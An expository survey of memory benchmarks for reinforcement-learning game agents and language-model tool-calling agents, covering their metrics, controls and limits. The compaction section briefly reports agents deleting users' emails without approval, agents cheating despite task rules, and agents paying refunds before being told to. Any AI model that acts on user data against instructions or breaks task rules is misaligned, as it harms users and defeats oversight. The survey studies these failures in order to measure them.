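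The two agents probably need different changes. In Battleship and Minesweeper, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the hidden state and the number of memory layers, with three seeds per setting. Larger hidden states tended to reduce the gap, but adding layers beyond a certain point made the bias more negative. So Agent A might benefit from a larger hidden state and Agent B from fewer layers.

A small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent remembers well. In Autoencode, the Transformer scored about 0.25 in both versions at every difficulty level, which is the expected score from guessing if there are four suits. Its gap is close to zero because it didn't learn to play the cards back even when they were on the screen. In contrast, five human players averaged 0.79 on the easy visible version and 0.28 on the hidden one.

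### Seven networks with memory

Wang and colleagues trained seven memory designs on every game and difficulty level, with five seeds each. These were a GRU, a simplified GRU called MinGRU, a state space model called LRU, a standard Transformer, a linear Transformer that needs less compute, a gated delta network (GDN), and a network that adjusts some of its own weights during the episode. A separate connection bypassed the memory so that a policy could ignore its history when that history wasn't useful.

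Averaged over all games, every design had a negative memory bias, but its size varied widely. In the visible version of Navigator at medium difficulty, the memoryless network scored 0.86, the LRU 0.91, MinGRU 0.74 and the Transformer −0.49. This version doesn't require memory, so ranking the four by memory from these scores would be meaningless. Average biases were also negative in repeats with PPO on the easy versions and with DQN on three games.

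GDN and MinGRU are the paper's main example of equal scores with different causes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.469 and 0.471 on the hidden versions. GDN's gap was smaller by 0.090, and its bias was more negative by 0.091. These differences nearly match because, by the formula above, agents with equal *H* and the same *V*₀ must have equal values of bias minus gap.

Wang and colleagues conclude that GDN is better at working out the hidden state but harder to train. The scores for individual games support this only in part:

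| Game | Network | Visible | Hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hard | GDN | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, hard | MinGRU | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Navigator, easy | GDN | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Navigator, easy | MinGRU | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

In CartPole, GDN and MinGRU score about equally when they can see everything, and GDN scores much higher when they can't, which is good evidence that GDN has better memory. In Navigator, GDN also has the smaller gap between the two versions, but only because its score with the treasure in view is already so low that it can't fall much further. MinGRU scores higher in both versions of Navigator.

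The LRU's average bias is negative only because of Tetris, where its raw score is about 0.65 lower than the memoryless network's. Over the other nine games, its average bias is about +0.02. The Tetris result is puzzling because the memoryless network has exactly the same average and standard deviation in the visible and hidden versions at all three difficulty levels. Either it never learned to use the visible pile of blocks, or something is wrong with the comparison.

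The memoryless network's score on the hidden version shows whether memory helped at all, but neither measure uses it. In the hard hidden version of CartPole, the memoryless network scored 0.31 and the LRU scored 0.95. Their scores on the visible version were almost equal, so memory probably explains the gap. In the easy hidden version of Skittles, the memoryless network scored 0.41 and beat five of the seven memory designs.

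### Recall density

The gap indicates how well an agent copes with hidden information, but not which observations it uses. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues calculate gradients, the rates at which the network's output changes when one pixel in one past image changes slightly. They use the same backward pass as in training, but continue it back to the pixels.

Let *Q*(*a*) be the network's estimate of the value of action *a* at the current step *n*. For the image at an earlier step *t*, add up the absolute gradients over all pixels and actions:

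*g*(*t*) = Σ over actions *a* and pixels *p* of |∂*Q*(*a*) / ∂*p*|.

The share of that image is

share(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / [*g*(0) + *g*(1) + … + *g*(*n*)].

If an episode had three images with *g* = 3, 1 and 6, their shares would be 30%, 10% and 60%. Recall density is the average of these shares over many episodes. Because episodes differ in length, Wang and colleagues express time as a fraction of the episode, from 0 at the start to 1 at the current step. A second version of the measure uses action probabilities instead of values.

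The definition implies several limits on what recall density can show about dependence.

Recall density can miss a dependence because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and this is more likely the more securely a network stores a category. The one-unit network that stores a T-maze sign as +0.86 or −0.86 is an extreme case. After 50 corridor squares, the stored value has long since settled, so a slight change to the original sign has practically no effect. Almost all of the recall density would go to the image at the junction, even though replacing a north sign with a south sign would reverse the turn.

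A gradient can also overstate a dependence because it doesn't measure how much a pixel actually varies. Suppose a value estimate is nine times a background pixel in image 1 plus one times a cue pixel in image 5. Image 1's share is 90%, even if the background pixel is the same in every episode and only the cue changes the estimate.

An old image may change the estimated action values without changing which action is best, for example by raising every value by the same amount. The version that uses action probabilities avoids this problem. The shares always add up to 100%, so they don't show whether the total effect is large or negligible.

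In a visible game, successive images also repeat much of the same information. A network that reads a Battleship marker from six images and averages the results spreads its gradient over all six, but in ordinary play it produces the same output as if it had read only the latest image.

Finally, recall density does not measure policy memory length, because its time scale is relative to the length of the episode. The first third of an episode is at least 20 steps before the end in a 30-step episode, and at least 2,000 steps before the end in a 3,000-step one.

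### Irrelevant history in fully observable games

Visible games are a useful reference for recall density because the current image contains everything that affects future rewards. An ideal value estimate would give that image the entire share. But Wang and colleagues found that images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every visible game, both for all the memory designs taken together and in breakdowns for individual designs. They call this effect value smearing.

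Some of these old images showed little more than an empty board and the agent's past moves. The LRU and GRU had reached stable scores that varied little between seeds, so unfinished training probably doesn't explain the problem. The bypass around the memory didn't prevent it.

The pattern doesn't come only from the difficulty of predicting distant rewards. In one test on the visible version of CartPole, Wang and colleagues trained an LRU agent to estimate only the next reward, and its estimates still depended on old images. They also found smearing with DQN, and PPO's action probabilities depended on irrelevant history in the same way.

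POPGym Arcade suggests that smearing may be one cause of negative memory bias, but says that proving this needs more work. The dependence could also be a by-product of whatever made the network hard to train.

### Contaminated hidden states

Changing an old observation and checking the later decision is a more direct test than a gradient. Wang and colleagues recorded episodes of trained agents, altered an early part of each recording, and fed the result back through the network. They then compared the relative value of each action,

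*Q*(*a*) − average *Q* over all actions,

which removes any change that affects every action equally.

In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues added random noise to a single image. This changed the relative values many steps later, and sometimes the preferred action. With an LRU agent in CartPole, a noisy image could still change the preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. They call this recurrent state contamination, because the disturbance enters the hidden state and stays there. They show similar examples with PPO and DQN.

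A noisy image is unlike anything in training, so the fault might lie in the part of the network that processes images. To rule this out, POPGym Arcade also shuffled the first few observations of a recording, so that each image was ordinary and only the order was unusual. Later decisions still changed in Battleship and Minesweeper with the LRU, and in CartPole with a Transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state to contaminate.

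These tests have two main limits. The paper illustrates the effect with selected episodes and does not report how often actions change overall. The experimenters also altered recordings instead of live games, so the tests show that an agent chooses differently but not how much reward it would lose. An agent may easily recover from one odd move in Battleship, but in Minesweeper such a move may hit a mine.

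A single example can still establish that a policy depends on the distant past. If the agent's choice changes when only an image from 100 steps earlier differs, the policy's memory length is at least 101 by the definition of Ni and colleagues, provided that the altered episode counts as a possible history. This can happen even in a visible game, where the best policy needs a memory length of only 1.

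Recall scores alone can't show this. An agent that scores 100% in a T-maze turns the way the sign indicates in every episode tested, but an unusual image halfway down the corridor might also change its turn. If no test episode contains such an image, an agent that the image would disrupt gets the same score as one that depends only on the sign.

### POBAX: checking that memory can help

POPGym Arcade uses pairs of games to find out why an agent got its score. Tao and colleagues check whether better-informed agents score higher on a task to decide whether it belongs in a memory benchmark. They call tasks that pass "memory improvable", and their library, POBAX, contains only such tasks.

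For each task, a memoryless agent with the normal observations sets a floor, and a reference with more information sets a ceiling. A memory agent that scores between the two has probably benefited from remembering.

The choice of ceiling matters. Tao and colleagues describe three levels of information in Battleship:

1. The agent learns only whether its last shot hit.
2. It has a chart of all its hits and misses.
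3. It also sees where the ships are.

The second level is what an agent with perfect memory could work out. An agent usually can't reach the third, because memory can't reveal a ship that the agent hasn't found. Even an agent with excellent memory could remain far below the third level.

The tasks range from a ten-step T-maze, included as a basic check, to simulated robots that the agent controls from single camera frames. In RockSample, an agent must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. It can test rocks from a distance with a sensor, whose accuracy falls from 100% at the rock itself to 75% at the far side of the grid. The better-informed agent sees the latest reading for every rock. For Crafter, a survival game, Tao and colleagues created a gap by hiding the player's inventory.

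The experiments tested a GRU trained with PPO, a variant with an additional learning objective for partially observable tasks, and a Transformer-XL. Each was tuned separately for each task and run with 30 seeds. All three scored above the floor and below the ceiling, which suggests that memory helped and that there is still room for better memory designs.

The floor and ceiling agents sometimes differ in network type as well as information. In RockSample, the ceiling agent used a recurrent network because it performed better, even though the agent didn't need memory. In Crafter, the ceiling agent used a Transformer. The floor agents were memoryless, so part of the gap between floor and ceiling may come from the type of network. Memory bias measures this effect. A memoryless agent with the better information would separate the effect of the network from that of the information, and Tao and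 colleagues used one for most of their other tasks.

Their work also gives a reason for caution about the Arcade results. They show that scores can change with the network's width or the number of games it plays in parallel, and they attribute some surprising results in earlier benchmarks, including POPGym's Battleship, to differences in tuning and testing. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for all their main experiments. They chose those settings by testing a memoryless network, MinGRU, the LRU and the linear Transformer, but not GDN, the GRU or the standard Transformer. Some of GDN's more negative bias could therefore come from settings that suit it less well.

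### Synthetic tasks with adjustable memory demand

Hiding part of a game changes the memory demand all at once. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct tasks in which the memory demand increases gradually. They start from the set of past steps an agent needs to predict the next observation and reward as accurately as it could from the full history. They call this set the memory demand structure. In a task where the agent must name the card from four steps ago, the reward depends on that card and the current answer, but not on the cards in between.

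The information a step adds depends on which other steps the agent already knows. Suppose two fair coins each show 0 or 1, and the next observation is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Either coin alone gives no information about that observation, but together they give one bit, so whichever coin the agent learns second supplies the whole bit. Wang, Li and colleagues average over the possible orders, which credits each coin with half a bit.

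Their first family of tasks extends this idea to more numbers. The agent observes a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. The first *k* are random, and each later one is the fractional part of the sum of the previous *k*. At every step, the agent earns 1 if it correctly predicts which of eight equal intervals the next number will fall into. With *k* = 3 and the numbers 0.50, 0.70 and 0.35, the sum is 1.55, so the next number is 0.55, in the fifth interval. If the agent doesn't know one of the three numbers, every interval is equally likely.

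The group trained agents with PPO and DQN for a million steps each, with ten seeds. Scores fell as *k* increased for all the memory designs tested. A plain recurrent network did about as well as an LSTM on these sums, or slightly better, but the LSTM did clearly better when the rule added squares of the numbers instead. The group also tested rules that changed over time and rules that depended on the first number in the sequence. Rules that depended on the first number lowered scores more, probably because the agent had to remember it for the whole episode.

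However, raising *k* increases both the memory demand and the amount of arithmetic, because the agent has more numbers to add and more whole units to remove. Showing all *k* numbers at once to a memoryless network would measure how much of the decline comes from the arithmetic.

The second family deals with this problem by modifying an existing task. Let *s*ₜ be the original state at step *t*. The agent observes a mixture of the current and previous states,

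*o*ₜ = *s*ₜ + *w* · *s*ₜ₋₁,

with *o*₀ = *s*₀ at the start. It can recover the original state exactly:

*s*ₜ = *o*ₜ − *w* · *s*ₜ₋₁ = *o*ₜ − *w* · *o*ₜ₋₁ + *w*² · *o*ₜ₋₂ − …

Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original task remains the best one here, because no information is lost. The experimenter can raise *w* from 0 to 1 in increments. An observation from ten steps ago has a weight of about 0.1% at *w* = 0.5 and about 54% at *w* = 0.94.

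The middle part of the formula shows that this long dependence needs little storage. An agent that has worked out the previous state can subtract *w* times that state from the new observation and forget everything older. But any error in the stored state carries over, multiplied by *w*. The error halves at each step when *w* = 0.5 and never shrinks when *w* = 1. A higher *w* therefore requires memory that is both longer and more accurate.

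In a simple test task, the state was a new random number at each step, and the agent had to name the interval it fell into. PPO agents did steadily worse as *w* rose. In CartPole the decline was weaker, and in a variant that subtracts the previous state, results improved again at the highest setting. At that setting the agent observes the change from one state to the next, which seems easier to use than a partial difference.

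The third family delays rewards and leaves the observations unchanged. The total reward for any sequence of actions stays the same, so the best policy is still memoryless. Wang, Li and colleagues describe this as a test of forgetting, because a memory network has to learn to ignore history that doesn't help it choose actions. Scores fell with longer delays in one task but showed no steady decline in CartPole, and the memory networks did no better than a memoryless network.

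Delayed rewards make credit assignment harder even for a memoryless agent, so a lower score here does not by itself show that a network fails to ignore irrelevant history. The difference between the scores of agents with and without memory at each delay is more informative, and it measures a memory bias. Even if that difference were zero, the memory network could still depend on old observations. Altering those observations would test whether it does.

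## Delayed-cue tests for language-model agents

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a language-model agent usually isn't trained on the task it is tested on. It consists of a language model, already trained on large amounts of text, and tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a name and arguments. A program called the harness feeds the model text, runs its calls and returns the results. In a delayed-cue test, the cue is something the user wrote in an early session, the delay is the work that follows, and the choice is a later tool call whose arguments should reflect the cue.

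*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) gives a simple example. In January, a user mentions that they still go to Blue Bottle for coffee when they're out early enough. Much later, the user writes that they are out early and asks for a small latte for pickup. The agent has to place the order at Blue Bottle, although the request doesn't name a cafe.

In the arrow task, an agent that forgets the arrow still scores 50%. A tool argument, however, can be any cafe, date or amount, so there is no fixed chance level. Testers have to measure the baseline by running the same agent without the history.

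### Text in the window and notes in a store

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. This limit, called the context window, corresponds to the context length *K*. If the January message is still in the window, the model can attend to it directly. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) distinguishes three ways to handle histories that are too long for the window: compressing older text within the window, letting the agent write and look up its own notes, and keeping the history in an external store and searching it on demand.

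Coding agents mostly use compaction when the context window is nearly full. The harness has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary.

An agent with an external store can use an earlier message successfully only if the message was saved as a note, the agent searches the store, the search returns the right note, the agent applies it, and the resulting call is valid. If each step works 90% of the time when the previous steps have worked, the agent succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases. The only failures that resemble forgetting are those where the note is missing or the search can't find it.

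A store also makes the policy's memory length ambiguous. Once the note is back in the context window, the model needs only the most recent text to choose the cafe. Its memory length is then short by Ni and colleagues' definition, unless the store counts as part of the agent. Artifacts raise the same question for a robot.

### Direct questions make the task easier

Most memory benchmarks for language models test recall with direct questions about a long conversation. Rathi and colleagues object that a question such as "Which messaging platform does the team use?" reveals that a stored fact is needed, and which one. An instruction to post an update in the team's channel requires the same fact without mentioning platforms, so the agent has to realize that it needs to look something up.

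*Locomo-Plus* (2026) applies delayed-cue tests to conversation. Its items pair an early cue with a later message that doesn't resemble it, whereas the original LoCoMo benchmark mostly asks for stated facts. According to *JustMem* (2026), a system that works from the full text scored 57% on LoCoMo and 22% on the Locomo-Plus items. A-Mem, which keeps organized notes, fell from 68% to 18%. If the full-text system had the whole conversation in its window, missing notes can't explain its drop. But the two benchmarks use different items, so some of the difference in scores may come from harder reasoning or stricter scoring.

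### Mem2ActBench: filling in a tool call from memory

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, build their tasks backwards, from the correct call to the request:

1. A model rewrites records from two tool-use datasets as conversations, and the researchers mix in unrelated chat. This gives 2,029 sessions of about 13 turns each.
2. A model extracts facts from the sessions, groups them by topic and puts them in order. It drops facts that conflict with later ones, such as a liking for fish in a user who is now vegan.
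3. A model picks a tool and fills in its arguments from these facts, for example a flight search with a maximum price of 500 dollars.
4. Another model writes a request that calls for this search but omits the remembered values, such as a request for a flight within the budget mentioned earlier.

A filter then rejects requests that contain a remembered value or a recognizable part of one, such as the last digits of an account number. Another model tries to reconstruct the tool call from only the request and the tool's documentation, and the task is discarded if it succeeds. This catches indirect hints, such as a request for pasta and pizza when the hidden value is "Italian". Human experts checked 200 of the 400 remaining tasks and judged that 91.3% of those require memory. At that rate, about 35 of the 400 may not.

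Mem2ActBench uses phrases like "the budget I mentioned earlier", which prompt the agent to look back. It therefore tests whether an agent can find and apply a stored fact more than whether it notices that it needs one. Rathi and colleagues deliberately avoid such phrases.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's arguments that are right) with recall (the share of the required arguments it got right):

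F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If a call needs three arguments and the agent supplies two, one of them correct, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4. Shen and colleagues gave the agents the correct tool in the main test, so that the score would reflect only the arguments. They tested seven memory systems with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for the smallest and largest:

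| Memory system | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| LTMemory (plain retrieval) | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| MemTree | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 14.2 | 29.0 |
| LangMem | 17.1 | 24.0 |
| SCM | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Generative Agents | 14.4 | 22.4 |

Plain retrieval nearly matched the best system on the large model. Shen and colleagues report a "tool accuracy" of 87% to 97%, which they define as requiring the right tool and an exact match on every argument. In a separate test, only 14% to 18% of calls met that standard, so the higher figures must reflect a looser one.

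A comparison of retrieval methods is more informative about memory. The F1 score was 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best ordinary retriever, and 53.8 with exactly the right facts supplied. Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, since perfect retrieval would add 23 points. But even with all the facts it needs, the agent falls 46 points short of a perfect score. Some of that loss involves arguments the user never specified, where the agent made up a plausible value instead of using the tool's default, so memory of the conversation could not have supplied the right value.

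### Memories paired with tasks they do and don't bear on

A model may score higher with a memory than without it because the memory contains the relevant fact, or because the added text has some other effect. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses control tasks to separate these explanations. Its memories are records of web pages that an agent visited. A model answers a question twice, once with the memory and once without, with the same unrelated filler text in its context window both times. The difference in reward is the memory's utility for that question.

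One test paired 60 memories with questions in three ways. In an answer-bearing pair, the memory contains the answer to the question, and few other memories do. A matched control pairs the same memory with a question of the same broad type that it doesn't appear to answer. A random pair matches it with any other question from the same domain.

| Pairing | Pairs | Correct without the memory | Correct with it |
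|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing | 139 | 12% | 46% |
| Matched control | 146 | 14% | 17% |
| Random | 872 | 21% | 27% |

The matched controls make two alternative explanations unlikely. If any page from the same kind of website helped with that type of question, the controls would have improved about as much. And since each memory appears in all three groups, the result can't be due to the answer-bearing group having better memories. Within the same memory, the average gain was 0.33 higher on answer-bearing pairs than on controls, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.46. The difference was 0.50 in a repeat with new memory positions and 0.60 with a second model.

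This result is unsurprising because the pairs were selected by their answers, and Yang and colleagues treat it first as a check that their method works. They also had a model select memories without seeing the answers. On 32 such pairs, accuracy rose from 16% to 50%, while the controls showed no gain.

The controls don't remove every side effect of adding text. Moving a memory to a different place in the window changed 10% of individual results, and the study has no condition that adds irrelevant text of the same length. On random pairs, adding the memory made 12% of the wrong answers right and 15% of the right answers wrong. Improvement on a single pair is therefore weak evidence that the memory was useful.

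The benefit of a memory also depends on how it is written. In a related comparison, full page records, which averaged 9,228 tokens, gave answer-bearing pairs an advantage of 0.32 over controls. Summaries averaged 323 tokens and gave an advantage of only 0.06. Shortened records helped about as much as full ones if they still contained the answer, and didn't help otherwise.

The study uses direct questions, which the model answers in a single step without calling tools. It found no measurable benefit on two sets of coding tasks, even with full records. Its method would suit tool calls, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to them.

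### Right calls without memory of the cue

An agent can comply with an early instruction by default. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacts the history, and the user then prompts the agent to continue without approving any deletions. No agent deleted emails before compaction, but agents did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

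The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions without it, 28 had deletions and 47 did not. Those 47 are among the 70 sessions that look like successful recall, even though the agent no longer had the instruction. It probably didn't delete emails in them because that wasn't its usual next step. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five wordings of the prompt to continue, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

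Wang, Zhang and colleagues correct for default behaviour in a larger set of tests, in which an agent chooses between an option that complies with the instruction and one that doesn't. Let *c* be the share of compliant choices after compaction, *c*₀ the share when the history never contained the instruction, and *c*₁ the share when the instruction appears right before the choice. The corrected score is

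(*c* − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀).

The corrected score is 0 if the early instruction has no effect and 1 if it works as well as a fresh one. The correction matters because, in one set of agent histories, the summaries kept only 12% of the instructions but the agents still complied 54% of the time.

The instruction may also reappear later. When the experimenters repeated it in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. That condition tests obedience over a short delay. An agent can also shorten the delay by repeating a constraint while it works, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed in some recorded coding sessions. In those recordings, keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints users had stated at the start.

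Information can also survive in files. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents tasks long enough to need several compactions. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge, more frequent compaction barely changed the scores, because an agent can see its progress by rereading its files. The rules of the task were not in those files. In one benchmark, an agent had to rebuild a program, and the rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth had lost 1.93. A good score late in such a run is therefore not evidence that the agent still has its early instructions. The lost rules did not explain cheating in this study, since the agents that cheated began before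 the first compaction.

Tools can leave similar traces. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests agents across linked sessions. In one example, a customer and an agent agree on a refund, the customer asks the agent to wait, and a later session calls for the payment. In early trials some agents paid at once, so the later session appeared successful before the agent had done anything in it. The researchers now count a success only if the required change happens during the later session, and they check that neither the request nor the database contains the agreed amount. With these safeguards, agents without memory completed none of the memory-dependent tasks in the main pilot, but 83% to 100% of comparable tasks that didn't require memory.

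### Wrong calls when the fact is available

In DolphinBench, an agent can fail a task because it never searches for the relevant messages. To check that each task is solvable, Rathi and colleagues ran a model called GPT-5.6-Luna twice with those messages and twice without them, and kept only the tasks it passed with them and failed without them. When the same model had to find the messages itself, its best score was 70.67%. The remaining failures are mostly problems with storing, finding or recognizing the facts, since the model could do the tasks once it had them. The score doesn't show whether an agent searched and found nothing or never searched, but a log of its searches would.

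That reasoning doesn't apply to other models. With the same harness and built-in memory, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 65.67% and MiniMax M3 scored 26.50%. The solvability check used only GPT-5.6-Luna, so MiniMax M3 might have failed many of the tasks even with the messages in its context. The memory company Mem0 produced the benchmark, and its product ranks first in two of the three comparisons, so independent replication would be useful.

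An agent can also find the right fact but write an incorrect tool call. Shen and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply for long values such as web addresses, which agents may cut short or copy with wrong characters. When the agent had to choose among five closely related tools, it picked the right one 70% of the time, compared with 94.5% when only one was available.

In other cases the agent has the fact and doesn't act on it. Mishra and Mishra examined 55 sessions in which a retrieval system had returned the latest value of a fact that had changed, and the agent used that value in only 30. Retrieval often returned the old value as well, with nothing to show which was newer. The true number is probably a little higher, because their automatic check missed some values agents had written in a different format.

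Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed for a different reason. Even with the complete history, it succeeded in only 75% of the refund tasks with changed amounts, compared with 100% for the three main models. It quoted the remembered amount, noted that only the customer's claims supported it, and asked for a supervisor's approval. This may be the right behaviour for a real customer service agent, although the benchmark counts it as a failure. Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend comparing each model's score with its own score on the complete history.

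### Steps, tokens and sessions

For a game-playing agent, a delay of 100 steps means 100 observations and 100 actions. A language-model agent has no such natural unit. One turn may be a single word from the user or a tool result of several thousand tokens. The histories that Wang, Zhang and colleagues assembled have nearly the same number of tokens but differ greatly by other counts:

| Type of history | Tokens | Turns | User turns | Conversations or task records joined |
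|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 101,121 | 519 | 257 | 128 |
| Tool use | 100,142 | 120 | 9 | 7 |
| Web research | 100,481 | 310 | 1 | 1 |

A turn averages about 195 tokens in the chats, 837 in the tool-use records and 324 in the research records, so no single rate converts one unit to another. The number of tokens determines whether the cue is still in the context window. The number of steps indicates how many decisions the agent has made since the cue, and the number of sessions indicates how often it has had to carry information into a new conversation.

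When the harness compacts the history, the number of compactions also matters, because each new summary draws on the previous one and can't restore what was lost earlier. The token count doesn't determine this number. Salle and colleagues set the same limit for every model, but the models filled their windows at different speeds and so compacted different numbers of times.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring a curve of retention against delay. They placed an instruction at the start of histories of different lengths and checked whether it survived one compaction. On tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. At 100,000 tokens, one of the better summarizers kept the instruction in 36% of cases. But the summarizer also has to fit a longer history into a summary of roughly the same size, so the decline isn't due to distance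 alone.

Shen and colleagues measure the position of the earliest relevant fact as a fraction of the history. A-Mem scored about 36% when that fact was in the first quarter and about 25% when it was in the second, whereas a simple loss over time would have made the oldest facts the hardest to use. However, each quarter contains different tasks, so the dip may partly reflect their difficulty. Moving the same fact to different places in the same history would separate the effect of position from that of task difficulty.

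The delay in tokens can differ between agents even when the script is fixed. DolphinBench gives every agent the same user messages, about 500,000 tokens for each simulated user, but each agent writes its own replies. An agent that writes longer replies therefore puts more tokens between the coffee preference and the latte order.

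## What the tasks share, where they differ, and which controls they need

Each task in this table gives the agent information early and makes a later action depend on it. Ni and colleagues estimated most of the memory and credit assignment lengths for the game tasks.

| Task | Cue | Longest delay tested | Do actions change what the agent sees? | Shortest sufficient memory | Credit assignment length | Known shortcut | Known failure other than forgetting |
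|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker's T-maze | Sign on the first square | 70 steps; a million in a later version | Yes | Whole corridor | Whole episode | Waiting a step, if a clock is visible | Never learns to reach the junction |
| Road-sign task | Light on one side | Under 400 steps | Yes | 1 step | Not estimated | Following the wall | Hits a wall or enters a dead end |
| Memory Length | −1 or +1 at step 1 | 99 steps | No | Whole episode, or 2 steps with the last action as input | 1 | Repeating the last answer | Training signal stops after 30 steps |
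| Passive T-Maze | Goal shown at the start | About 1,500 steps | Yes | Whole episode | 1 | None known | Falls behind in the corridor |
| Active T-Maze | Goal shown one square behind the start | About 500 steps; about 600 in a later version | Yes | Whole episode | Whole episode | None known | Never fetches the cue |
| POPGym recall tasks | Playing cards | 830 steps | No | From 2 steps to the whole episode | 1 | Repeating the last answer in Repeat First | Possibly the learning algorithm, in Autoencode |
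| MiniGrid-Memory | Object in a room | Depends on the route | Yes | At most 51 steps | At most 51 | Corridors that fit in the context window | Never looks at the object |
| POPGym Arcade | Whatever the hidden version leaves out | Most of an episode | In most games | From a few steps to the whole episode | Varies | Playing well without the missing information | Plays badly with everything visible |
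| Language-model tool calls | Fact or instruction in an early message | Up to about 500,000 tokens | Yes, through replies, notes and files | One stored fact | None, as the agent doesn't train on the task | Default behaviour, or hints in the request | Never searches, or writes an invalid call |

Tasks in which actions don't change the observations avoid navigation problems, but they can let the agent record the cue in its answers. The Passive T-Maze prevents this by penalizing every wasted step, but an agent can then score badly just by walking imperfectly.

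### What a success guarantees

Suppose the cue is random and nothing the agent observes later reveals it, apart from records the agent made itself. If the agent reliably chooses better than chance, information must have travelled from the cue to the action. The agent's accuracy sets a minimum on the amount of information that travelled.

Let *C* be a left-or-right cue with equal chances, *A* the agent's choice, and *E* whether that choice is wrong. H(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* in bits, so H(*C*) = 1. For someone who knows the choice, learning whether it is wrong amounts to learning the cue. Therefore

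H(*C* | *A*) = H(*E* | *A*) ≤ H(*E*),

since knowing the choice can't, on average, increase the uncertainty about the error. For an agent that is right 90% of the time,

H(*E*) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and the information that the choice carries about the cue is

I(*C*; *A*) = H(*C*) − H(*C* | *A*) ≥ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Accuracy | Minimum information from cue to choice |
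|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

These figures apply to an agent's true accuracy, which a short test estimates imprecisely. If an agent gets 90 of 100 episodes right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 82% to 95%, and an accuracy of 82% guarantees only about a third of a bit.

*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound based on the number of memory states. If a junction has *K* equally likely targets and the agent's memory can take *M* different values, each value can lead to at most one target, so the agent succeeds with probability at most *M*/*K*. With 16 targets and four memory values, its success rate can't exceed 25%, and it needs at least 15 values to reach 90%. The proof assumes that the observation at the junction is independent of the correct target,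 which isn't true for the wall-following robot.

Neither bound shows where the information was stored. It may have been in the hidden state, the context window, the agent's last action, its position or a file. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) uses a "floor-memory" task to show why ordinary episodes can't reveal which kind of storage an agent used. The floor type is the cue, and an agent can store it internally or by moving to one of the walls. One of the two agents in the study has no internal memory. To find out which storage an agent uses, the experimenter lets it see the cue and act, then moves it partway through the episode. If the agent returns to its original wall and collects the reward, it must have used internal memory.

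Another method is to make the external record unreliable. Martin and colleagues prove that any environment with artifacts has a control copy, with the same observations, actions and rewards, in which no observation guarantees that an earlier one occurred. But their definition accepts any reduction in certainty, so a record that is right 99% of the time would qualify and still let an agent pass. For a balanced two-way cue, the experimenter has to reduce the record's reliability to 50% to make it uninformative.

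A success also leaves other delays and other uses of the cue untested. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested other uses by adding "runes", markers in the corridor that change what the cue means. If a rune can only reverse the cue, the agent can store the current answer and switch it at each rune, which takes two memory states. If another rune can restore the original cue, the agent must also remember the original, which takes four. Three of the seven designs they compared with their own had their lowest success rates on combinations of runes that need at least four states. An agent that passes a test of remembering a left-or-right sign may therefore still be unable to revise what it remembers.

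### Swapping the cue

The most direct way to test whether a choice depends on the cue is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. In the arrow task, an experimenter would proceed like this:

1. Freeze the trained policy and record an episode with a left arrow.
2. Make a copy in which the arrow points right. Keep the blank screens, question mark, past actions, clock and random seed the same.
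3. Feed both versions to the network and compare the probability of pressing left at the question mark.
4. Repeat with episodes that began with a right arrow.

If the press follows the arrow in both directions, the policy depends on the arrow at that delay. If the press doesn't change, the policy may still have recorded the cue in its earlier actions. A policy that copies its last answer would keep pressing left after the swap, because the recorded left presses are still in its input. The experimenter can check for this by letting the agent act afresh after the swapped arrow, so that its later actions can change too.

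A change in the action doesn't by itself show that memory is guiding it. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) found this with a robot policy called Mem-0 in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In one task, the robot picks up a block from one of several trays and must later return it to the same tray. The researchers created pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but that ended in exactly the same present, including the camera image, joint positions, instruction and clock. They then queried the frozen policy once with each memory, using the same random seed.

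| | Return the block | Swap two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Success in ordinary episodes | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
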